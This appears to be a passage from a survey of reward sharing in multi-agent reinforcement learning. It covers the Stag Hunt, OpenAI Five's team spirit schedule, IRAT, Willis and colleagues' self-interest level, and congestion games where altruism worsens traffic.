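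| **Markov Stag Hunt** | Pick plants for 1 point each | Step on the stag together for 5 points each | The agent on the stag loses points |
| **Harvest** | Pick a young plant for 1 point | Wait until it is mature, when picking it gives both agents 2 | The partner takes the young plant |
| **Escalation** | Stop early | Keep stepping on the lit square together for 1 point each per step | The agent left behind loses more the longer the streak was |
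| **Escalation Pong** | End the rally early | Keep the rally going for 1 point each per hit | The agent that did not miss loses more the longer the rally was |

Training took 200,000 episodes for each of the first two games, 500,000 for Escalation and 380,000 for Pong. In each game, Peysakhovich and Lerer compared one particular agent's payoff in pairs with no, one and two prosocial agents. Pairs generally cooperated less when the risk was greater and more when they included prosocial agents. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with the risk and the number of prosocial agents, because a pair can cooperate for slightly more or less time. The other two games mostly involve a yes-or-no choice, whether to hunt in one and whether to wait in the other.

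A single prosocial agent was useful in Harvest but helped little in the Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, if one agent waits for plants to mature, its partner often comes across mature plants and can easily learn to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves towards the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent often steps on the stag by accident while its partner is elsewhere and gets gored, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to save the other from being gored, but the effect was still weaker than in most of the other games.

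The agents must also experience cooperation before they can learn to prefer it. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away, the agents never learned to hunt it, because two agents exploring at random are unlikely to catch it at the same moment. Changing how much an agent values a joint catch has little effect if the agent has never experienced one.

The size of the penalty alone can determine whether agents learn to cooperate. *AllenAct* (2020), a paper on a software framework for training agents, reproduces the Markov Stag Hunt with a stag that covers four squares. Agents learned to hunt together when the penalty for stepping on the stag alone was 0.5, 1 or 2 points, but picked plants when it was 3.

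### When both agents share and it still fails

Tang and colleagues later tested full sharing in a harder version of the hunt, with a monster in place of the stag and apples worth 2 points instead of 1. An agent that met the monster alone lost 2 points, while agents that caught it together earned 5 each. Agents that learned from the shared reward earned clearly less than agents trained with reward randomization, Tang and colleagues' own method.

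Reward randomization trains separate pairs of agents on many altered versions of the rewards, tests them all in the original game and continues training the best pair there. Some altered versions had no penalty for meeting the monster alone, so the agents could practise catching it without being put off. Reward sharing keeps that penalty, so the pair still loses 2 points when one agent meets the monster alone.

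Sharing did better in Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents could surround prey together, but the larger could also eat its partner. Under the standard rules, an agent loses as many points as the mass it loses. Selfish agents usually learned to keep apart, while agents with a fully shared reward reliably learned to hunt together. When these cooperative agents then trained on their own rewards, their average score rose from 3.8 to 4.3. They still cooperated without sharing, though slightly less often, and they hunted alone more often, which was more efficient.

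Tang and colleagues also tried rules that did not penalise agents for losing mass. With the shared reward, the smaller agent then rarely hunted and instead waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. This raised the pair's total because the partner gained points and the smaller agent lost none. The agents were correctly maximising the reward they shared, so a designer who wanted them to hunt would have to change the game's own rewards.

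### A partner that takes advantage

In the Stag Hunt, an agent can safely value its partner's reward because the partner does best by cooperating in return. Doing so is risky in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent with α = 0.5 learns from the average of the two rewards and therefore always cooperates. A selfish partner then defects and gets 4, while the agent gets 0.

Two selfish agents would have earned 1 each, so one-sided sharing raises the collective return from 2 to 4 but leaves the prosocial agent worse off than if it had been selfish. A designer who cares about the pair might accept this, but not one who cares only about the prosocial agent. For games of this kind, Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend strategies that cooperate only if the partner does.

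A very high α can also harm the pair. An agent will give up α/(1 − α) points to give its partner one, which is 1 point when α is 0.5 but 9 points when it is 0.9. In the Stag Hunt example, an agent with an α of 0.9 starts to hunt when it thinks its partner is only 7.5 per cent likely to hunt. At that threshold, an agent that hunts instead of foraging loses 2.7 points on average and its partner gains 0.3, so the pair loses 2.4. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn against values near 1 because of this danger. The theorem guarantees a better result once learning has finished with a partner that adapts, but a nearly selfless agent can lose a great deal if its partner does not adapt.

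Altruism can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Suppose cooperating with a defector earns −2 instead of 0, and both agents add half of their partner's reward to their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5 to each agent and mutual defection 1.5. If only one agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3, so each agent's best response is to do whatever its partner does.

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies such games when neither player knows how altruistic the other is. If the loss from cooperating with a defector is larger than the gain from exploiting a cooperator, the same payoffs and correct beliefs about altruism can support both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium. Players may also defect because they doubt their own beliefs, even when those beliefs favour cooperation. Altruistic agents can therefore fail to cooperate just because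 they do not expect each other to cooperate.

It is hard to rule out exploitation by choosing a better learning rule for everyone. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) shows that a single player pursuing its own reward can exploit learners designed to settle on the actions with the highest total reward. More generally, it proves that when each player learns only from its own actions and rewards, no learning rule can guarantee the highest total while giving no player a reason to deviate. A player could deviate, for example, by following the common rule but feeding it altered versions of its own rewards.

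An agent can protect itself by being selective. In Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, each agent gives away part of its reward, and gives more to those that treat it well. It judges another agent's friendliness by comparing how well off it is estimated to be after that agent's actual action with how well off it would be if that agent had acted in its usual range of ways. An agent can also choose whom to play with. Agents that can choose their partners learn to seek out cooperators and to avoid or punish defectors (*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, 2026).

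Differences in generosity may also be useful during training. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of agents that valued others' rewards to different degrees. Their results suggest that these agents learned better and more general policies than agents from populations with uniform preferences.

### When the partner's reward is invisible

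A prosocial agent needs to know what its partner earned. That information is easy to get in a simulation, but a person or another company's robot does not usually reveal its reward. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) therefore had agents estimate it. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applied the same model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

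The estimate is most useful when all agents value the same things, as they did in the main experiments. If the partner has different goals, the agent may give the partner something it does not want. The method also needs the partner's observations and actions during training, which a designer who controls only one agent may not have.

Mohamed and colleagues tested three games, and in all of them the best agents that used estimated rewards earned a higher collective return than selfish agents. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave, the best agents using estimates did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards earned a higher collective return than those using estimates, but almost all of the extra harvest went to one agent.

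The settings with the highest collective return often left one agent with almost nothing, because someone still had to clean or pull the lever. Mohamed and colleagues addressed this by having each agent track everyone's estimated earnings across episodes and give less weight to its own gains when it was ahead. In Escape Room, the agents then shared the lever-pulling instead of always leaving it to the same ones.

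## A team reward phased in during training: OpenAI Five

Most of the agents described so far trained with a fixed amount of reward sharing. OpenAI started its Dota 2 agents on mostly individual rewards and moved them towards a team reward as they improved. Ohta suggested something similar for soccer agents in 2003 but did not test it.

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes about 20,000 moves. OpenAI Five controlled its five heroes with copies of one neural network, and it learned by playing against itself and its earlier versions. In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

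### Solo and team rewards

A reward for winning alone would come very rarely, so OpenAI also rewarded events that human players generally consider good or bad. Some of these rewards go to one hero and others to the whole team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists more than twenty, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| **Winning the game** | 5 | Every hero on the team |
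| **Destroying a first-tier tower** | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| **Gaining 100 gold** | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| **Dying** | −1 | The hero that dies |

Team spirit, τ, then mixes each hero's reward with the team's mean. If one hero gains 100 gold, which is worth 0.6, it keeps the full reward when τ is 0. When τ is 0.3, it keeps 0.456 and each teammate gets 0.036. When τ is 1, all five heroes get 0.12. A tower is worth 2.25 to every hero at any τ, because each hero's reward already equals the mean. Raising τ therefore also makes towers and victory count for more relative to a hero's own gold and survival.

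The 100 gold also lowers the reward of each of the five opponents by 0.12, because the procedure subtracts the opposing team's average reward. The two teams' rewards therefore add up to zero. OpenAI (2018) explains that this keeps the agents from finding situations in which both teams gain, such as gathering gold side by side without fighting. The subtraction works the same way at every τ, so even heroes with a team spirit of 0 have some common interest, since all five get 0.2 when an enemy hero dies.

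### The schedule and the reason for it

OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that it raised team spirit, τ, from 0 to 1 during training. Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, reported that the agents at first stole kills from each other and began to fight together as team spirit rose. OpenAI's later paper gives a starting value of 0.3, probably because it describes a different training run, since the run that beat Team OG began five days after the 2018 announcement.

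OpenAI later trained a second system, Rerun, using the final version of the game and the training code from the start. Its team spirit stayed at 0.3 for 13 days and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1 later but stopped the run after about two months, when Rerun was winning over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

OpenAI's stated aim was always a team spirit of 1, because only the success of the whole team matters. It started with a lower value to reduce the variance of the gradient, the estimate of how to change the network computed from each batch of games. A hero rewarded mainly for its own actions can more easily learn the basics of moving and fighting.

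### How much noise the teammates add

Suppose that all heroes' rewards fluctuate independently and by the same amount. A hero's own reward has a weight of 1 − 0.8τ in its signal, and each teammate's has a weight of 0.2τ. The standard deviation of a sum of four independent, equal fluctuations is twice that of one, so the teammates together add noise of 0.4τ:

own signal ÷ teammates' noise = (1 − 0.8τ) / (0.4τ)

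This ratio is 10.5 when τ is 0.2 and only 0.5 when τ is 1.

However, the ratio exaggerates the advantage of a low τ because it leaves out the noise in the hero's own reward, which is present even without sharing. The fourth column of the next table includes this noise and gives the number of trials a hero needs to detect that an action raises its own reward, as a multiple of the number needed without sharing. The last column gives the total number of points the teammates must gain before a hero benefits from giving up one point of its own.

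| Team spirit τ | Weight on own reward | Own signal ÷ teammates' noise | Trials needed | Teammates' gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No noise from teammates | 1 | No gain is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 10.5 | 1.01 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 6.3 | 1.02 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.11 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.1 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

Raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 less than doubles the number of trials needed, but raising it from 0.8 to 1 nearly triples it. By 0.8, the incentives have already changed a great deal, though not completely. For example, if a hero dies to save two teammates, the team takes one penalty of 1 instead of two. At a τ of 0.8, this still lowers the hero's own signal slightly. It raises the signal only if τ is above 0.83.

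The calculation leaves out several things:

- A hero's actions affect its teammates' rewards. Those effects are part of what it should learn, so treating everything that comes from teammates as noise makes sharing look worse than it is.
- Teammates' rewards are not independent. In a team fight, all five heroes may do well or badly together, and then averaging removes less of the noise. If two heroes compete for the same gold, one gains what the other loses, and averaging removes more.
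- The opponents' average adds noise at every τ. If the opponents' rewards were just as noisy and also independent, the ratio at a τ of 0.2 would be about 1.8 instead of 10.5.
- The learning algorithm subtracts the reward it expected, so only unexpected fluctuations matter.

### Did the schedule matter?

OpenAI compared constant values of τ in smaller runs that covered roughly the first week of training, but it never tested the schedule in isolation. It measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which an agent that acts at random scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 105, and the version that beat Team OG scores 254. Agents with a τ of 0 were the quickest to reach ratings below 125, while agents with a τ of 0.5 were the quickest to reach 150 and 175.

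This supports starting with a low τ and suggests that the best value rises as the agents improve. But 175 is far below the final system's level, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* only hypothesizes that a τ of 1 is best later on. OpenAI also lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, and none of these runs compared a rising τ with a constant one.

Rerun's success shows that agents can play at a superhuman level without ever reaching a full team reward. It does not show that 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun also benefited from training on the finished game and code from the start.

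In another experiment, the agents received a reward only for winning or losing. All five heroes always got the same reward, so τ made no difference. The agents learned to beat the hand-written program consistently and reached a rating of 155, but they needed far more games. Part of the delay must come from how rarely the reward arrived, so the experiment does not isolate the delay caused by sharing.

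OpenAI also briefly tried choosing τ at random from four values for each game and telling the agents which one applied. It hoped the agents would explore both selfish and selfless styles of play, but dropped the idea when it did not seem to help.

Rerun provides one hint that a low τ can make learning less stable. Its agents got worse once they began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by anyone. The original system did not have this problem, and OpenAI had added the item to it only after raising τ to 1. The researchers suspect that the item made rewards more variable. Full sharing could plausibly have helped, since the team's mean reward changes little when a valuable item passes from one teammate to another.

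Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) had less success with the method. In *Megaverse*, a simulator for training agents in three-dimensional worlds, they raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. This helped in building a tower, but made no difference or did harm in every other task. Sharing may have helped with the tower because the reward for placing a block doubles with each level of height. An agent that lays a block at the bottom earns 1, while a teammate that later places one three levels up earns 8. Without sharing, agents have little reason to build the lower levels for others.

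### A fixed mixture or a changing one

The formula for team spirit can be rearranged:

signal = team mean + (1 − τ) × (own reward − team mean)

Each agent gets the team reward, plus a bonus for doing better than average or a penalty for doing worse. This bonus or penalty shrinks to zero as τ approaches 1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such schemes in a general form, as a team reward plus a term for each agent that may change during training.

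The closest test of a changing mixture of rewards against a fixed one comes from computer networks. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, trained routers to divide traffic among several paths so that the busiest link in the network was as lightly loaded as possible. The global reward was 1 minus the fraction of that link's capacity in use. A local reward used the same formula but counted only some links. The "direct" version counted links attached to the router, and the "basin" version counted all links the router could send traffic to.

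Mao and colleagues also summed the global and local rewards, using either fixed weights or a weight on the local reward that shrank during training. The table shows how many of ten training runs converged in each of three networks.

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Direct local only | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Basin local only | 5 | 5 | 2 |
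| Global + direct, fixed | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Global + basin, fixed | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Global + direct, shrinking | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Global + basin, shrinking | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Neither kind of reward worked well alone. With the direct local reward, failed runs in the simple network usually had their most or least loaded link just beyond the links that counted towards any router's reward.

Mixing clearly helped, but the evidence for changing the mixture during training is weaker. With the shrinking weight, 43 of 60 runs converged, compared with 36 of 60 with the fixed weight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shrinking weight gave a lower peak load in only three of the six comparisons.

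Mao and colleagues recommend the fixed mixture because the one that changed during training was sensitive to its settings. Their routers learned repeatedly from stored experience, and the stored rewards went out of date as the weight changed. OpenAI Five largely avoided this problem because it used each piece of experience about once, soon after collecting it. Storing the local and global rewards separately would also help, because the program could then recompute the mixture with the current weight.

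### Two policies for each agent

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the two rewards separate by giving each agent an individual policy that learns from its individual reward and a team policy that learns from the team reward. During training, the individual policy chooses the actions, and both policies learn from the results. Early on, a penalty keeps the team policy close to the individual one. This penalty gradually fades while another grows and pulls the individual policy towards the team one. After training, the agent uses only its team policy.

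They tested this method, IRAT, in a simulated football game where four agents attacked a defending team. The team reward was 1 for a goal, and individual rewards encouraged good positioning, passing, shooting and keeping the ball. IRAT reached an average of six goals per game within 5 million training steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million.

Agents with only individual rewards improved quickly, but after about 15 million steps they began to score less, as they found ways to earn those rewards without scoring. Agents that learned from the sum of the individual and team rewards also started well but finished below IRAT. Agents with the team reward alone matched IRAT, but only near the end of the 50 million steps. A fixed mixture can therefore speed up learning and still lead to a worse final policy, which is a reason to phase out the individual reward.

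An abrupt switch from individual to team reward can fail too. In a smaller task, three agents had to reach a landmark at the same moment, but it was too small for them all to reach without colliding. Their individual rewards encouraged them to approach it and avoid collisions. Agents that switched to the team reward halfway through training learned no useful policy, and neither did agents trained on the team reward alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents can quickly forget their earlier skills after the switch because the team reward comes too rarely to maintain them. IRAT did much better than all the alternatives, but none of those changed the reward gradually, as OpenAI did.

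### When individual rewards are the wrong start

Starting with individual rewards makes sense if an agent can learn something useful by itself, as a Dota 2 hero can. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019) describes an experiment in which a learning agent played a two-against-two sports game with a scripted teammate. The agent learned no useful policy when it got a reward of 0.8 each time its team won the ball and a penalty of 0.8 each time its team lost it. When the same reward and penalty applied only to the agent's own gains and losses, it became an attacking player. To train a defender, the researchers then added a penalty when the teammate lost the ball, but no reward when the teammate won it.

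The cooking game Overcooked gives the opposite result. In one of its kitchens, a counter separates two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. A finished soup earns 20 points, and the game's built-in training rewards add 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, found that the agents learned to cooperate when the two chefs split these extra rewards equally, but not when the rewards went only to the chef who performed the action. Without the split, the chef passing ingredients gets nothing until a soup is delivered, which rarely happens early in training.

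Sharing also adds fewer trials with two agents than with five. By the same calculation as before, with the noise in an agent's own reward included, a full team reward doubles the number of trials needed with two agents and multiplies it by five with five agents.

Urgun and Gungor used a program to measure which actions the extra rewards favoured or how they divided the credit. A language model then used these measurements to revise the rewards. The revised rewards led to the highest scores in all three tasks tested, beating those from a similar language model that lacked the measurements. When the researchers changed only which chef got the credit for placing ingredients, cooperation almost disappeared.

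*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) also uses a language model to rank situations. It turns the rankings into frequent individual rewards, which agents receive alongside a rare team reward. In one rescue episode, an agent received a penalty when its teammate made significant progress while it did nothing special. Such a penalty is the reverse of reward sharing. It discourages laziness, but it could also penalise an agent that was right to wait.

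Individual rewards are not always necessary. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, cites earlier results from the video game StarCraft in which agents that shared a network and received only a team reward did as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment.

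## How much must be shared to end a social dilemma

OpenAI wanted its Dota 2 agents to end up with a full team reward, but agents often cooperate with much less sharing. Sharing also makes learning noisier, so a designer may want agents to share no more than necessary. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out how much is necessary in simple games. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperating is still every agent's best choice, whatever the others do. If the level is close to 1, a little sharing is enough.

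### The level in three small games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting raises an agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 3. If both agents retain a share *s*, a defector keeps *s* of its extra point but loses a fraction 1 − *s* of the 3 points that its partner no longer earns. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

3 × (1 − s) ≥ 1 × s, which means s ≤ 3/4

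When both agents keep exactly 3/4 of their rewards, each gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whether it cooperates or defects. If both keep slightly less, cooperating is better in both cases. They therefore need to give away only about a quarter of their rewards, half as much as under a team reward.

Willis and colleagues also analyse versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The table gives an agent's own reward in each outcome.

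| | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Defecting increases an agent's own reward only against a cooperator in Chicken, and only against another defector in the Stag Hunt. In both cases, it raises the agent's reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2, so the condition is 2 × (1 − *s*) ≥ *s*, or *s* ≤ 2/3.

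A level exists for every game that meets their definition of a social dilemma, which has three conditions:

- An agent that cooperates always raises the collective return, whatever the others do.
- Each agent can gain by defecting in at least one situation.
- Every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

The condition on the collective return guarantees that a team reward is always enough to end the dilemma. It excludes the Stag Hunt in the section on Peysakhovich and Lerer, where an agent that hunts alone loses 2 points. If one agent hunts while the other forages, the pair's total is −1, compared with 2 if both forage, so even a team reward doesn't make hunting the better choice in every case.

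### Larger groups

Suppose that *n* agents share equally, and that a defector gains G while the others together lose L. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

s × G ≤ (1 − s)/(n − 1) × L, which means s ≤ L / (L + (n − 1)G)

If G is 1 and L is 3, the level is 0.6 for three agents, 0.33 for seven and 0.03 for a hundred. The share an agent retains falls mainly because there are more agents to share with. At the limit, an agent always weighs its own reward three times as heavily as any one other agent's, because that ratio is L/G.

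Equal sharing can also make agents give away more reward than necessary. Willis and colleagues compare two three-agent games in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives away benefits worth 3. In one game, each of the other two agents gets 1.5. In the other, the agents form a ring and all 3 points go to the next agent. With equal sharing, each agent can keep at most 3/5 of its reward in either game if the dilemma is to be resolved. In the ring, however, an agent needs to share only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it. Each agent can give that neighbour a quarter of its reward and keep 3/4, as in the two-agent game.

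Willis and colleagues call the best result of such unequal transfers the general self-interest level. To find it, they look for the arrangement that ends the dilemma while letting the agent that keeps the least keep as much as possible. They then apply it to networks in which linked agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their formulas and the same reasoning give these levels:

| Network | Equal sharing, 7 agents | Best transfers, 7 agents | Best transfers, very large group |
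|---|---|---|---|
| **Each agent affects one neighbour** | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **All affect all, near ones more strongly** | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| **All affect all equally** | 0.33 | 0.33 | Close to 0 |
| **One central agent plays with each of the others** | 0.33 | 0.33 | Close to 0 |

A large group therefore needs a lot of sharing only if some agent depends on many others. In the last network, each outer agent affects only the central one, so the central agent has to share its reward with all six to get them to cooperate.

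Finding the best transfers requires checking every combination of actions, so computing time grows quickly with the number of agents. In one family of games, the program took 0.02 seconds for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17, and the time roughly tripled with each added agent.

The level also doesn't account for who ends up with the rewards. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns three times as much as the other in every outcome, the transfers that end the dilemma can leave both with the same amount, and the higher earner might well object to that.

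### An older measure

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, had asked a similar question. They add a multiple α of the collective return to each agent's own reward:

signal of agent i = own reward + α × (sum of all own rewards)

A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest collective return is an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that defects from mutual cooperation gains 1, while the collective return falls by 2, from 6 to 4. The defection reduces the agent's added term by 2α, which must be at least 1 to cancel the gain, so α must be at least 1/2. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio of personal gain to collective loss the appeal factor.

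Their scheme adds reward instead of redistributing it, but scaling every signal down by the same factor turns it into equal sharing. The retained share is then

s = (1 + α) / (1 + nα)

For two agents, a selfishness level α of 1/2 means each keeps 3/4 of its own reward, which matches the self-interest level. In Chicken, α is 1 and the retained share is 2/3, so the measures agree again. They disagree about the Stag Hunt. Joint hunting is already an equilibrium there, so the selfishness level is 0 and, by that measure, the agents need not share rewards. But two agents that each expect the other to defect will still defect, and Willis and colleagues want to rule that out.

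Willis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-agent game in which the collective return is highest if exactly two agents cooperate. When each agent keeps 3/5 of its own reward, all three such outcomes are equilibria, which would meet Apt and Schäfer's criterion. However, the agents still have to agree on which of them will defect, and equal sharing gives them no way to decide.

For some games, including a model of the tragedy of the commons, Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level is infinite. This can happen when agents can adjust their harvest by arbitrarily small amounts. Near the best total harvest, an agent that takes slightly more hardly changes the total. As the extra amount shrinks, the group's loss shrinks much faster than the agent's gain, so the appeal factor has no upper limit. Only a full team reward makes the exact optimum an equilibrium, though sharing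 slightly less would reduce the group's total only slightly.

### How caring about others can make traffic worse

Sharing can also create bad equilibria that selfish agents would avoid. Researchers have studied this in congestion games, where agents choose among resources, such as roads, that get slower as more agents use them. The price of anarchy measures how bad an equilibrium can be by dividing the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost.

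Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, cite a result that Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 for games with linear delays. If each agent gives a weight of 1 − α to its own cost and α to the total, the price of anarchy is

(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)

In routing games where delay grows linearly with traffic, the total delay at equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the minimum when agents are selfish, and up to 3 times when all agents care only about the total. Chen and colleagues explain that one agent's change of route can affect many others. An altruistic agent considers those effects, so it may stay on a route that a selfish agent would leave.

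An example with two drivers shows how this happens. The North Road and the South Road each take 10 minutes with one car and 20 minutes with two. Driver A's direct route is the North Road, and driver B's is the South Road. Either driver can take the other's road instead, but this adds a 15-minute detour. The table gives A's travel time first, then B's.

| | B goes direct | B takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
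| **A goes direct** | 10, 10 | 20, 35 |
| **A takes the detour** | 35, 20 | 25, 25 |

Selfish drivers always go direct, since it saves them time whatever the other does, and their combined travel time is 20 minutes. Suppose instead that both drivers care about the combined time and start on the detours, which take 50 minutes in all. If A alone goes direct, it saves 5 minutes but delays B by 10, and the total rises to 55. So both stay on the detours, although each would save 15 minutes if they switched together.

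This bad equilibrium appears once each driver gives its own travel time a weight of two thirds or less. Sharing can then keep the drivers on the detours, though it doesn't force them there, because the good equilibrium still exists. If the detour took 20 minutes, the total travel time would be three times the minimum, which is the highest ratio the formula allows.

The example isn't a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it. Their definition requires each step towards cooperation to help the group even if nobody else takes it, but a driver who is alone in taking the direct route can leave the group worse off. When a step doesn't help on its own, agents may need to change their behaviour together, and sharing rewards doesn't coordinate them.

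Bilò and Vinci, in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, propose announcing the best overall plan to everyone. Each driver then weighs its own travel time against the delay it would cause the others if they all followed the plan. If every driver gives the two equal weight, every equilibrium is optimal. In the example, A would go direct, because its detour would put it on B's planned road and going direct would not delay B.

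Altruism is more helpful when there are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects traffic. For linear delays, Chen and colleagues show that the price of anarchy then falls from at most 4/3 to 1 as all drivers become fully altruistic. But *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) finds that a mixture of altruistic and selfish traffic can cause more congestion than selfish traffic alone, and that the potential harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic.

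### Three games that need training

Larger games have too many policies to list and compare, so Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Each episode lasted 2,000 steps.

- **Commons Harvest** is the orchard from the first section, with seven agents and six patches of apples.
- **Clean Up** also has seven agents that earn 1 for each apple. Pollution builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples, which stops completely when pollution reaches 40 per cent. It takes at least two agents cleaning at the same time to reduce the pollution, and they earn nothing for it.
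- **Externality Mushrooms** has five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five, and a blue one gives 3, divided among the four that did not eat it. Eating an orange one destroys red ones. Whenever an agent eats a mushroom, more of the same colour grow.

The researchers added agents one at a time, training each on its own reward alone. The agents learned the game before playing in a full group, but in Commons Harvest this training ended in the collapse described in the first section. The researchers then lowered the retained share in nine steps, and the agents continued learning from their existing policies. Each stage took 9,000 episodes.

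Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, so if they still learn to cooperate, they probably would from other starting points too. This is the closest feasible test of whether cooperation is the best choice whatever the others do.

To pick the level, they found the retained share with the highest average collective return, then looked for a larger share whose result was not significantly worse. The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

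| Retained share | Weight on own reward relative to another agent's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

In Commons Harvest, the collective return rose from 295 to 540 when the retained share fell from 0.33 to 0.29, so the estimated level is at least 0.29 and below 0.33. All five runs recovered at 0.29, but the large standard deviation at 0.33 suggests that only some recovered there, while agents in the others depleted the apples.

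Results in Clean Up improved more gradually. Willis and colleagues place its level between 0.25 and 0.29, but this range depends on their statistical cut-off. They counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value at 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimated level would have been at least 0.29.

Five runs are few for such close comparisons, and the steps between retained shares are coarse. Each stage continued training from the previous one, so agents had trained for longer by the time they reached lower retained shares, and some of the improvement could come from that extra training. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more runs might change the estimates slightly.

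Even 540 apples is fewer than one agent picked when it was alone in the orchard. Sharing removed the reason to overharvest, but the agents still got in each other's way. Under a team reward, all seven would have earned more if one had used its old solo policy while the other six stayed in an empty corner.

### Better results than with a team reward

As a check, Willis and colleagues trained new groups of agents that had learned the game only by playing alone. These agents did not learn to cooperate without sharing, but they did with either the estimated self-interest level or a full team reward. The self-interest level gave the best results in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up. The researchers suggest that letting agents keep more of their own reward makes credit assignment easier and discourages lazy agents.

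These new agents also learned to cooperate with a retained share slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimate is therefore the amount of sharing that gets selfish agents to cooperate. Agents that have not yet become selfish may need less sharing.

Sharing also made new roles possible. In a recorded run of Clean Up, before sharing began, three agents cleaned the river at the start of each episode, left to pick apples and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After training with sharing, one became the full-time cleaner mentioned in the first section.

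At a retained share of 0.25, such a cleaner would receive an eighth of every apple. If the other six picked 4,613 apples in equal numbers, the cleaner would receive about 577, and each picker would have about 673 after sharing. Without sharing, the cleaner would get nothing. The cleaner is like the goalie in Balch's soccer teams, a role that the team needed but the individual reward did not support.

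### Why sharing did not help with mushrooms

In Externality Mushrooms, the collective return fell slightly as the agents shared more. To find out why, Willis and colleagues compared two kinds of agents, all trained on their own rewards alone. Agents trained in a gradually growing group ate more green mushrooms than agents trained in a full group from the start, so the researchers counted the first kind as cooperators and the second as defectors. They then tested every possible mix of the two in groups of five, and the collective return was highest with one defector. The game therefore does not meet their definition of a social dilemma, which requires that cooperating always raises the collective return.

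The agents also had a selfish reason to cooperate, though not an obvious one. In a group of five, eating a green mushroom gives an agent a reward of only 0.4, compared with 1 for a red one. But it also makes more green mushrooms grow, and the agent benefits when others eat those, so eating green mushrooms earns it more reward in the long run.

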